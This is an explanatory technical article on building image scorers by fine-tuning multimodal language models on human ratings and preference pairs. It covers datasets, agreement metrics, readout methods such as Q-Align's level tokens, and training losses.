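# Fine-tuning a multimodal language model on human ratings to score images

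## What is a fine-tuned image scorer, and what is it for?

An image scorer is a model that takes an image, usually with the text prompt used to generate it, and returns a number. A higher number should mean that people would like the image better. Developers now commonly build scorers by taking a multimodal large language model (multimodal LLM), which accepts images as well as text, and training it further on images that people have rated or compared. The main users are people who build or study image generators, which turn prompts into images. They need opinions on far more images than they could pay people to look at.

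*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) described a web app in which anyone could type a prompt, look at two generated images and choose one or declare a tie. One user's prompt was "Giant ice cream cone melting and creating a river through a city". Suppose the first image shows a glossy, well-lit cone above a dry street. In the second, the ice cream runs through the city, but the buildings lean and the colours are muddy. A scorer takes the prompt with one image at a time and returns a number, say 0.62 for the first image and 0.71 for the second. The higher score predicts that people will choose the second image.

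PickScore, a scorer that Kirstain and colleagues trained on more than half a million of these choices, correctly predicted the user's choice 70.5% of the time. Human judges who had not written the prompts scored 68.0%, and random guessing scored 56.8%. The marking scheme gives half a point when either the user or the prediction, but not both, declares a tie. The judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and PickScore's 2.5-point lead is small for a test of 500 examples. Both PickScore and the judges scored well below 100%, and someone who did not write a prompt does not know what its writer had in mind.

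### From language model to scorer

In a multimodal LLM, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors called visual tokens. *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from mPLUG-Owl2, a model whose encoder produces 1,024 visual tokens, which another module compresses to 64. The language model takes the visual tokens and the text tokens as input, and outputs the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next.

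Those probabilities already provide a crude score. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, whether a picture was a good image of its prompt, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The score agreed with human choices on 56.6% of pairs, where random guessing would get 50%, so knowing what is in a picture evidently does not make a model good at predicting which pictures people prefer.

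Supervised fine-tuning is meant to supply the rest. It trains the base model, which is the multimodal LLM before any training on human judgements, on examples with known answers. For each batch of examples, the training program compares the model's outputs with the human labels and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the difference. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) turned average human ratings into questions and answers in a fixed format, some about visual quality and some about the match with the prompt, and fine-tuned one model on both kinds. If the human labels are choices between images instead of ratings, training raises the chosen image's score relative to the rejected one's. HPSv3, a scorer that started from a model of the same Qwen family and was trained on over a million human comparisons, reached 66.8% in the test by Su and colleagues, compared with 56.6% for the base model.

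### Ratings and choices

Two research traditions meet in these models, and they put different questions to people.

In image quality assessment, the older task, several people grade a single picture, and the average of their grades is the picture's mean opinion score (MOS). The five-grade scale comes from television engineering and still appears in the standard for subjective image tests from the ITU (2023), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. For *KonIQ-10k*, Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) had 1,459 crowd workers grade the technical quality of 10,073 photographs from bad (1) to excellent (5), and kept 120 ratings for each photograph. Aesthetic assessment works the same way but with a looser question. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) gives the question used for the aesthetic predictor of LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, as "How much do you like this image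 on a scale from 1 to 10?" The resulting scorer needs no prompt and can grade any picture.

Preference modelling means predicting which of two images, made for the same prompt, a person prefers. The two images and the recorded choice form a preference pair. The Pick-a-Pic app let users choose on any grounds. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators had to rate each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then rank all four to nine images for that prompt. *HPSv3* (Ma, Wu and colleagues) asked for a choice based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence.

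The glossy cone above the dry street could earn a high MOS and still lose its pair, because only the person choosing between two images sees the prompt. A MOS of 4.2 also means something by itself, whereas a model trained on pairs learns only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every image made for one prompt would not change its predictions of which image people prefer. *A Comprehensive Study of Multimodal Large Language Models for Image Quality Assessment* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers who study human perception tend to trust paired comparisons more than single ratings. However, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of images.

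### Measuring agreement with people

Each tradition has its own way of evaluating scorers. Suppose people have given five images the mean opinion scores below, and two scorers, X and Y, have graded the same images on their own scales.

| Image | MOS | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| E | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

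*Rank correlation* (SRCC, after Spearman) looks only at the order. Rank the images once by MOS and once by score, and write $d$ for the difference between an image's two ranks. With $n$ images and no ties,

$$\text{SRCC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

An SRCC of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Scorer X swaps A and B, and scorer Y swaps D and E. Either swap makes $\sum d^2 = 2$, so both scorers have an SRCC of $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

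*Linear correlation* (PLCC, after Pearson) uses the values themselves. For scores $p_i$ and mean opinion scores $q_i$, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$, it is

$$\text{PLCC} = \frac{\sum (p_i-\bar p)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (q_i-\bar q)^2}}.$$

It reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. Scorer Y gets 0.90, while Scorer X gets 0.80 because its score of 1.5 for image E is far above the line through the other points.

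*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred image has the higher score. Five images make ten pairs, and if people always prefer the image with the higher MOS, each scorer gets nine right, or 90%. Real figures are much lower, partly because the two images in a pair can be similar in quality. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that their annotators agreed on 65.2% of pairs from two neighbouring versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, but on 93.1% of pairs that compared the newer version with GLIDE, a much weaker generator. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the pairs.

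Scorer Y equals or beats scorer X on all three measures, but Y picks image D as the best of the five, while X correctly picks E. *From Global to Granular* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that two models with the same SRCC can differ in where on the quality scale they rank reliably. It also compares two scoring formulas on two samples of equal size, drawn from the same dataset but with different spreads of quality. The formula that did better on one sample did worse on the other.

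### Four uses

**Measuring generators.** Developers run several generators on the same prompts and compare their average scores. Xu and colleagues did this for six generators with their own scorer, ImageReward, and got the same ranking as human judges, a Spearman rank correlation (SRCC) of 1.00. The usual measure at the time, the Fréchet Inception Distance, had an SRCC of 0.09 with the human ranking. It compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs and ignores the prompt. However, six generators is a small sample, and the judges were the paper's own researchers, who followed the ranking rules used to create the scorer's training data. Kirstain and colleagues ran a harder test on 45 generator configurations, which they ranked from 14,000 choices by real users. ImageReward's correlation with the users' ranking was 0.49, and PickScore's was 0.79. PickScore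 had an advantage in this test because its training data came from the same app as the users' choices.

**Filtering data.** A scorer that takes little compute can grade a web-sized collection. Schuhmann reports that LAION ran its aesthetic predictor over 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or higher, and the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on those. Only 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher. The choice of threshold affects what a generator learns from, including which people it sees. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that captions mentioning women were over-represented above 6.5 and captions mentioning men were under-represented. Scorers also filter the training data for later scorers. When Ma and colleagues assembled the training set for HPSv3, they kept only the photographs with aesthetic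 scores in the top tenth of their category.

**Picking the best of n.** Here the generator makes $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for a prompt $c$, and the user sees only the one with the highest score $r$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_i \in \{x_1,\dots,x_n\}} r(x_i, c).$$

Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the starting noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Human judges preferred the image that PickScore scored highest to a random image from the plain prompt in 71.4% of cases, and to the image that the LAION predictor scored highest in 85.1%. The second margin makes sense because the LAION predictor does not use the prompt.

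**Rewarding a generator in training.** A scorer that selects images or trains a generator goes by the name of reward model. In training, the generator produces images for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

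The first term is the average score of the images that the generator $p_\theta$ makes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting generator, $p_{\text{ref}}$. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two generators give every image the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter multimodal LLM on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of anonymous models. They combined its score with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no questions about each image, and used the combined reward to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev. In blind votes, the new version was rated 69 points higher than the old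 one. When the preference score was the only reward, it kept rising while the images stopped improving and then got worse, a failure known as reward hacking.

The last two uses are alternative ways to spend compute. Best-of-n needs no training but takes about $n$ times as much compute per image, while training takes a lot of compute once and adds none afterwards. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with correctness rather than beauty as the goal. The picker was an off-the-shelf multimodal LLM that scored images by its probability of "yes", and the training reward came from an object detector, so neither had been trained on human ratings. When people checked the images, the best of 16 was correct less often than a single image from the trained generator, by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. Most of the gap came from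 prompts that specified one object's position relative to another. At 16 images per prompt, best-of-n uses more compute in total than 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

### From formulas to language models

Engineers designed the first image quality measures by hand. PSNR adds up pixel errors between a damaged image and its original, and SSIM (2004) compares their local structure. A generated image has no original, so neither formula can score it. BRISQUE and NIQE, both from 2012, need no original and measure how much an image's statistics differ from those of natural photographs.

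Neural networks trained on ratings came next. In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) retrained object-recognition networks to predict the full distribution of human ratings for a picture. Hosu and colleagues trained a network on their 10,073 photographs, and its scores were about as informative as the average of nine human ratings. Its SRCC was 0.921 on photographs from the same collection and 0.825 on a different collection.

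Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho, however, argued in *CLIP knows image aesthetics* that training a network to recognize objects discourages it from registering composition, lighting or style, since a dog must be labelled a dog in any light. They proposed starting from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI had trained on images and their captions. One encoder turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for a text, and the closer the two vectors are in direction, the better the text fits the image. This match score predicts human preferences poorly (60.8% accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test, against 56.8% for guessing), but CLIP proved a good starting point. Between 2022 and 2023, four scorers built on CLIP or the similar model BLIP became standard tools.

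| Scorer | Starts from | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | ratings from 1 to 10 of about 440,000 photographs, generated images and logos |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 choices by users of a web app |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices by hired annotators |

These scorers are simple. The LAION predictor is a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image vector. Schuhmann also tried deeper networks, which had slightly lower error, but thought the linear one's top-ranked images looked best. PickScore keeps CLIP's architecture and multiplies the text vector by the image vector, so fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs. In ImageReward, text and image features interact before a small network computes the score. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward puts more weight on the match with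 the prompt than PickScore does.

All four were weak at recognizing what an image shows. Su and colleagues gave scorers one image with a correct and an incorrect description, and checked which scored higher. When the descriptions differed in where an object was, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored the correct one higher only 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The Qwen2.5-VL base model was right 97% of the time. A scorer that cannot distinguish positions cannot reliably reward a generator for placing objects where the prompt asked.

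In a 2024 study, Wu and colleagues expected multimodal LLMs to score images more accurately, because their image encoders had seen many related tasks, and to be less sensitive to changes people don't notice, such as a slight shift of the picture. Users could also ask about one region or attribute, and the model could explain its grade in text. In their tests on a set of smartphone photographs, without any fine-tuning, GPT-4V reached an SRCC of 0.87 when told to reason step by step, but the open model LLaVA-v1.6 reached only 0.55 with the same kind of prompt. Fine-tuning was the obvious way to improve open models. Q-Align trained one to grade pictures with words such as "good" and "poor", and HPSv3 trained one on preference pairs. Wu and colleagues had warned, however, that a model fine-tuned on descriptions of image quality might lose some of the general visual understanding that had made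 it attractive.

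## How does a language model give an image a number?

A scorer has to turn the language model's output, a probability for every token in the vocabulary, into one number per image. The method for doing so is the readout. After processing the image and the text, the model has a vector $h$, its last hidden state, which in mPLUG-Owl2 has 4,096 entries. Every token $w$ in the vocabulary has a vector $u_w$ of the same length. Multiplying the two vectors gives the token's logit, $z_w$, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

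$$z_w = u_w \cdot h, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

A readout can use the probabilities of a few chosen words, a number the model writes out, or the output of a small network attached to $h$, which bypasses the vocabulary.

### Level tokens

*Q-Align* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its readout on how people rate images. The organizers of a rating study show raters examples of each grade, and the raters then pick a grade or move a slider marked with grades. Decimals such as 3.457 appear only when the organizers average the ratings. Multimodal LLMs also tended to answer in words. When Wu and colleagues told five of them to rate the quality of 1,168 photographs, each model answered with an adjective at least 96% of the time, although the instruction did not rule out numbers.

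The datasets contain mean opinion scores, which Q-Align first converts into words. It divides the range between the lowest and highest possible scores into five equal intervals and labels each with a standard word from the ITU's scale. These words are its level tokens.

| Mean opinion score | Level token | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.8 | bad | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2.6 | poor | 2 |
| 2.6 to 3.4 | fair | 3 |
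| 3.4 to 4.2 | good | 4 |
| 4.2 to 5.0 | excellent | 5 |

A training example consists of an image, a question such as "Can you evaluate the quality of the image?" and the answer "The quality of the image is good." The wording of the question varies at random. Only the answer counts towards the training loss. This is the usual loss for language models, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token.

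To score a new image, the program supplies the question and the beginning of the answer, and reads the logits at the point where the level token should come. It keeps the five logits it needs, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and applies the softmax to those five alone, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The score is the average of the values 1 to 5, weighted by these probabilities:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i\,p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j}}.$$

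Wu and colleagues print the logits for one photograph:

| Level token | Logit | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 18.03 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| good | 18.38 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| fair | 14.63 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| poor | 11.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| bad | 9.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 4.39, which is the photograph's score. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "good" is 0.35 higher than the one for "excellent", which makes "good" $e^{0.35} \approx 1.4$ times as probable. The logit for "fair" is 3.75 lower than the one for "good", so its probability is close to zero. A second photograph got 77% for "poor" and 18% for "bad", which gave it a score of 1.87. When the model was asked about aesthetics instead of quality, the same two photographs scored 4.09 and 2.29.

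In these examples, the two most probable levels together place the image more precisely on the scale than the first alone. Wu and colleagues always saw adjacent levels as the top two, never a pair such as "good" and "poor", and concluded that the model understands the order of the words. But training could produce the same pattern without that understanding, because images near the boundary between two levels are labelled with one or the other.

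The readout takes a single pass through the model and generates no text. On one consumer graphics card, Q-Align scored about 23 images per second.

### What the five intervals lose

Suppose three photographs have mean opinion scores of 3.39, 3.41 and 4.19. In training, the first is labeled "fair" and the other two are labeled "good". The first two get different labels despite almost identical ratings, while the last two get the same label even though their scores differ by 0.78 points.

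How large is the error on average? Assume that the ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 and that a model names the correct level every time with complete certainty. It then gives the score $i$ to every image in interval $i$. The interval is 0.8 wide, and its midpoint is $0.6 + 0.8i$. The mean squared error within it has two parts: the variance of an even spread, $0.8^2/12$, and the squared distance from the value $i$ to the midpoint, $(0.2i - 0.6)^2$. Averaged over the five intervals, this gives

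$$\frac{0.8^2}{12} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(0.2i-0.6)^2 = \frac{4}{75} + \frac{6}{75} = \frac{2}{15} \approx 0.133,$$

or a typical error of 0.37 points. Tang and colleagues state the result as 18/125 (0.144), but the integrals in their own appendix add up to 2/15.

More than half of this error is harmless for most purposes, because the values 1 to 5 are an evenly stretched version of the midpoints, which run from 1.4 to 4.6, and even stretching changes neither SRCC nor PLCC. The remaining 4/75, a typical error of 0.23 points, does blur the ranking. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by comparing original scores with their five-level versions. The SRCC between the two was 0.952 on KonIQ, the photographs from Hosu and colleagues, and 0.920 on AVA, a large collection of photographs with aesthetic ratings. A model that always chose the right level for KonIQ photographs, and returned only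 the level, would therefore reach 0.952, compared with Q-Align's 0.940.

Averaging over the probabilities can recover much of the loss. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs among images that it cannot tell apart. Near a boundary both labels occur, so a well-trained model divides its probability between them. Suppose it can estimate a photograph's mean opinion score with a normally distributed error of 0.3 points. The three photographs would then score as follows:

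| Mean opinion score | Label | Score from the label alone | Score from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.39 | fair | 3 | 3.49 |
| 3.41 | good | 4 | 3.51 |
| 4.19 | good | 4 | 4.48 |

The first two photographs again have similar scores, and the third scores much higher. Multiplying the averaged scores by 0.8 and adding 0.6 undoes the stretch and recovers the original ratings to within 0.01.

This recovery depends on the model spreading probability across several labels. If it learned to predict each image's label with near certainty, the scores would return to 3, 4 and 4. This spread also doesn't measure disagreement among raters. If half the raters call an image excellent and half call it bad, the average is 3, the label is "fair", and the training data doesn't record the split. DeQA-Score, a later variant of Q-Align, trains on the spread of the ratings instead of a single label.

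### Scores written as digits

A more obvious method is to train the model to write the score as a number, such as "3.41". Wu and colleagues trained a version of their model on KonIQ to write scores with two decimals, and compared it with the version that used level tokens. The figures are averages of SRCC and PLCC.

| Test images | Level tokens | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| KonIQ (photographs from the training collection) | 0.941 | 0.921 |
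| SPAQ (smartphone photographs) | 0.887 | 0.858 |
| LIVE Challenge (other photographs) | 0.857 | 0.793 |
| AGIQA-3K (generated images) | 0.754 | 0.731 |
| KADID-10k (artificially distorted images) | 0.679 | 0.524 |

On photographs like those in training, the two versions performed almost equally well. The version with digits did much worse on KADID-10k, which contains deliberately distorted images. Training on SPAQ instead of KonIQ widened the gap on both KADID-10k (0.741 against 0.485) and generated images (0.755 against 0.657). The version with digits did not beat the best earlier scorers in any of the ten comparisons.

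Wu and colleagues' explanation is that level tokens build on what the model can already do. A model that normally answers in adjectives must learn to answer in numbers before it can learn which numbers are right. But the version with digits must have learned the format to reach 0.921 on KonIQ. The explanation has to be that it learned a narrower rule that fits little beyond the training photographs.

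The training loss may be another reason. It compares tokens and doesn't account for the distance between numbers. If the correct answer is "4.00", "3.99" has every digit wrong, while "4.90" has only one wrong. Level tokens have the same flaw in a milder form, since "bad" and "good" are equally wrong for an excellent image. The last digit of a mean opinion score is also largely chance. If single ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of 120 ratings is still uncertain by about 0.05. A model trained on "3.41" has to fit that noise, whereas the label "good" hides it.

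The comparison also seems to change both the form of the answer and how the score is calculated. The level-token method averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities, while a number written as text is a single answer that leaves out the probabilities of other answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from the averaging rather than from the use of words.

Another problem with written scores is that whole numbers often produce ties. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers for generated videos, some of which return whole numbers from 1 to 5 or labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad". These scorers gave so many videos the same score that their pairwise accuracy fell sharply. One of them, LiFT, put the better video first in only 1.75% of pairs when judging how well videos matched their prompts. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing because a tie counts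 as a miss. Such a scorer is of little use for picking the best of 16 images if six of them tie for the highest score.

### The probability of "Yes"

Su and colleagues asked an untrained base model "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This method is closely related to the level tokens. An earlier method, Q-Bench, divided the probability of "good" by the combined probability of "good" and "poor". Wu and colleagues point out that this is the same weighted average with two levels instead of five.

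This readout is convenient for generated images because the question can include the prompt used to make them. It also suits preference pairs, since no one has to label the chosen image "fair" or "good".

Su and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model in this way on ImageReward's comparisons. It retained more of the base model's visual reasoning than the same model with an added network, but it was about 2 percentage points less accurate at predicting preferences. They attribute the shortfall to a constraint on what the model can fit, and their formula does contain a tight one. It computes the predicted chance that people prefer image $x_w$ to image $x_l$ as

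$$\sigma\big(P(\text{Yes}\mid x_w) - P(\text{Yes}\mid x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. So even when one image is excellent and the other is noise, the formula cannot give a preference a probability above 73%. Using the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No" as the score would remove the limit, since logits have no upper bound.

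The same readout can compare two images directly. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the model both images, the prompt and a list of criteria, and ask whether image 2 is better than image 1. The reward is the probability of "yes", so it rates an image relative to a reference. To choose the reference, RewardDance generates several candidates for each prompt, compares them with one another and keeps a top-ranked one. The model also learns to explain its answer. In one training format the explanation comes after the "yes" or "no", so the program can read the probability and stop before the model writes the explanation. A simpler version looks at one image at a time, for jobs that require many quick scores.

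### A small network on the last hidden state

The remaining option is to leave the vocabulary out. A small network, usually known as a head, takes the hidden state $h$ and returns a number. In the simplest case it is one linear layer,

$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The score has no fixed range and no natural zero, which is no drawback when the labels are preference pairs. HPSv3 has a head. So does the reward model that Ban and colleagues trained on votes from Arena: they place a special marker after the image and the prompt, and a single linear layer reads the hidden state at that marker.

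RewardDance objects that heads do not fit a model trained only to predict the next token, and so leave part of what it learned unused. But the two readouts are mathematically similar. The logits of "Yes" and "No" are also linear functions of $h$, and their difference, $(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$, is the linear head's formula with particular weights. The important difference is that pre-training has already connected the vectors for "Yes" and "No" to questions and answers, while $w$ starts with no such connection, so training may have to change more of the model to make $w$ useful.

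Lian and colleagues also used videos to compare the readouts within one family of base models, InternVL3. One task was to spot deformed bodies and violations of physics, and the other was to judge how well a video matched its prompt. "Familiar" videos come from the same collection as the training data, and "new" ones come from other generators. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Readout | Defects, familiar | Defects, new | Prompt match, familiar | Prompt match, new |
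|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on the last token | 74.7 | 78.7 | 72.4 | 31.9 |
| Probability of "yes" | 75.4 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 31.4 |
| Linear layer on a special marker | 75.9 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 58.4 |
| Network that reads several layers | 78.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 60.3 |

The plain linear layer and the probability of "yes" came within about a point of each other in every column, so this test doesn't support the idea that answering in words is inherently better. Both failed on the prompt match of new videos, where their scores clustered at a few values even though neither method is limited to a few values. The special marker avoided this failure but did worst on defects in new videos. The network in the last row is Lian and colleagues' own design, which collects information from several layers of the model instead of only the final one. It did best in every column, but a design usually does well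 in its inventors' tests, and scoring videos differs somewhat from scoring images.

### New symbols and a regressor

Tang and colleagues combined the two approaches in Q-Scorer. They add five new symbols to the vocabulary, one for each of Q-Align's intervals. The model learns to answer with the right symbol, and a small network with two hidden layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units then computes the score from that symbol's 4,096-entry vector. The training loss is the usual language-model loss for the symbol plus the squared difference between the computed score and the mean opinion score. Because the second term uses the exact rating, training distinguishes 3.41 from 4.19, even though both fall in the same interval.

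For a fair comparison, Tang and colleagues retrained Q-Align with LoRA, the method they used for their own model, Q-Scorer. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On KonIQ, Q-Align had a PLCC of 0.932 and an SRCC of 0.938, and Q-Scorer had 0.959 and 0.948. A version with the new symbols but Q-Align's weighted average instead of the network had 0.944 and 0.942, so the symbols and the network each account for roughly half of the improvement.

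Tang and colleagues use five symbols even though a network computes the score. They argue that a model that always answers with the same symbol will produce nearly the same vector for every image, which gives the network little information for computing a score. Their results support this only in part. When trained on KonIQ alone, a version with one symbol did marginally better on KonIQ than the version with five (0.960 and 0.950). The version with five did better when the training data combined several collections. VideoScore, which adds no new symbols and puts a linear layer on the last token, did learn slowly. Its SRCC on KonIQ was 0.882 after two passes through the data and 0.908 after six, while Q-Scorer had 0.945 after two.

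One weakness of Q-Scorer's new symbols is that, even after training, some of the probability frequently goes to other tokens, whereas Q-Align's five words together often receive nearly all of it. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because the symbols were not used in pre-training.

### How much do the words' meanings help?

If level tokens work because the model has already learned what "good" and "poor" mean, other words should work much worse. Tang and colleagues tested this on KonIQ by changing only the five tokens in Q-Align's method.

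| Tokens, from best to worst | PLCC | SRCC |
|---|---|---|
| excellent, good, fair, poor, bad | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| bad, poor, fair, good, excellent | 0.922 | 0.931 |
| five, four, three, two, one | 0.924 | 0.934 |
| apple, fog, tree, bag, car | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| five new symbols | 0.944 | 0.942 |

A model trained to call the best photographs "bad" and the worst ones "excellent" lost only 0.010 in PLCC and 0.007 in SRCC. With "apple" for excellent and "fog" for good, it lost even less. Tang and colleagues conclude that the words' existing meanings interfere with scoring, which would explain why meaningless symbols did best. But the choice of words made little difference. With about 7,000 rated photographs to learn from, the model could evidently attach the five grades to almost any five tokens.

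These photographs came from the same collection as the training data, where digits also did well, so the meanings of the words might still help with unfamiliar images. The test of "apple" and "fog" did not include KADID-10k, but Tang and colleagues tried the new symbols, with the plain weighted average, on five other collections. The symbols had a higher PLCC than Q-Align's words on four of the five. Their SRCC was higher on one, equal on one and lower on three. No difference was larger than 0.017. On KADID-10k, the SRCC was 0.622 for the symbols and 0.632 for the words, a much smaller difference than the gap of 0.155 between level tokens and digits on the same images. Q-Align's advantage over digits therefore probably has little to do with the meaning of "good". More likely causes are that each answer is a single token with only five options, and that the score is an average over all of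 them.

Training a model to rate images with ordinary words can interfere with its other tasks. Tang and colleagues showed models a picture of a man, asked whether it matched the description "The man's mood is good", and allowed two answers, one beginning with "Yes" and one with "No". The base model answered "Yes, his mood is good". After Q-Align's training, the model answered "The man is good", which follows the sentence pattern of the quality ratings. It made the same kind of error on a question about bad weather at sea, while Q-Scorer gave a permitted answer both times. They also report that the probability of all the level words rose sharply after Q-Align's training, even for questions unrelated to quality. Two pictures are too few to show how often such errors occur. They don't matter if the model only scores images, but they would be a problem for anyone who also wanted it to check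 yes-or-no rubrics.

### Readouts in 2026

Recent scorers mostly use a readout that suits their training labels. Models trained on preference pairs tend to have a head that outputs the score, as in the Arena reward model and Su and colleagues' final model, while those trained on mean opinion scores still often use Q-Align's five rating words.

*Q-ReAlign-Pro-9B*, from Q-Future, the group behind Q-Align, keeps Q-Align's method but replaces the base model with one from the newer Qwen3.5 family. The formula changes only in the values of the five words, which are now 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Scores therefore run from 0 to 1, and the 4.39 from Q-Align's example would become 0.85. The new model's average SRCC over seven test sets is 0.896, compared with 0.869 for Q-Align. Because the readout is the same, the gain must come from the base model or its training.

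*SIQA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the five words to scientific figures. Experts rated each figure separately for how clearly it presents its content and for whether that content is correct and complete, and the model picks one of the words for each. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.69 to 0.91. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about figure quality rose much less, from 44% to 55%, although the training data included such questions. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the rigid format of the ratings. With only five possible answers in a fixed sentence, a model can learn which kinds of figures get which grade without learning to find the mistakes in them.

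Computing a score from token probabilities requires a model that exposes them. Li and colleagues could give multiple-choice questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but for the ratings they could use only models with public weights or an interface that reveals token probabilities. Spacing also matters, because " good" and "good" can be different tokens. Q-ReAlign therefore looks up each level word with a space in front of it, and Q-Future tells developers to keep the space when they move the method to another model. Q-Future also warns that the scores reflect the distribution of ratings in the training data and need recalibrating before anyone mixes them with scores from another scale.

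## What does the training reward and punish?

A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the human label, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss determines which errors matter most, so two scorers with the same base model and readout can learn different things from the same ratings if they are trained with different losses.

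### One correct level

Q-Align uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. If the label is level $y$ and the model gives that level a probability of $p_y$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y.$$

For the photograph that Q-Align scored at 4.39, the predicted probabilities were 58% for "good", 41% for "excellent" and 1% for "fair". The loss would be 0.55 with the label "good", 0.90 with "excellent" and 4.30 with "fair". If the label is "good", the next training step raises the logit of "good" in proportion to 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 and lowers the logit of "excellent" in proportion to 0.41. So training keeps moving probability towards one word, even when the next word on the rating scale is also reasonable.

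The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct level. If the label is "excellent" and the model gives it 60%, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 40% is on "good" or on "bad".

### Labels that keep the raters' spread

You, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*, replaced the single correct level with a distribution over all five. Their scorer, DeQA-Score, treats the ratings of an image as a bell curve with the raters' mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Level $i$ gets the part of the curve between $i-0.5$ and $i+0.5$:

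$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{i+0.5-\mu}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{i-0.5-\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an image with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7, the label looks like this:

| | bad | poor | fair | good | excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.003 | 0.096 | 0.458 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| After adjustment | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.056 |

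The adjustment is needed because a little of the curve lies beyond the ends of the scale. The five areas add up to 0.9986 instead of 1, and they give an average score of 3.39 instead of 3.4. DeQA-Score multiplies each area by one constant and adds another, choosing the two constants so that the total and the average are exactly right. When the raters agree almost perfectly, it instead divides the label between the two levels nearest the average, which here would be 60% "fair" and 40% "good".

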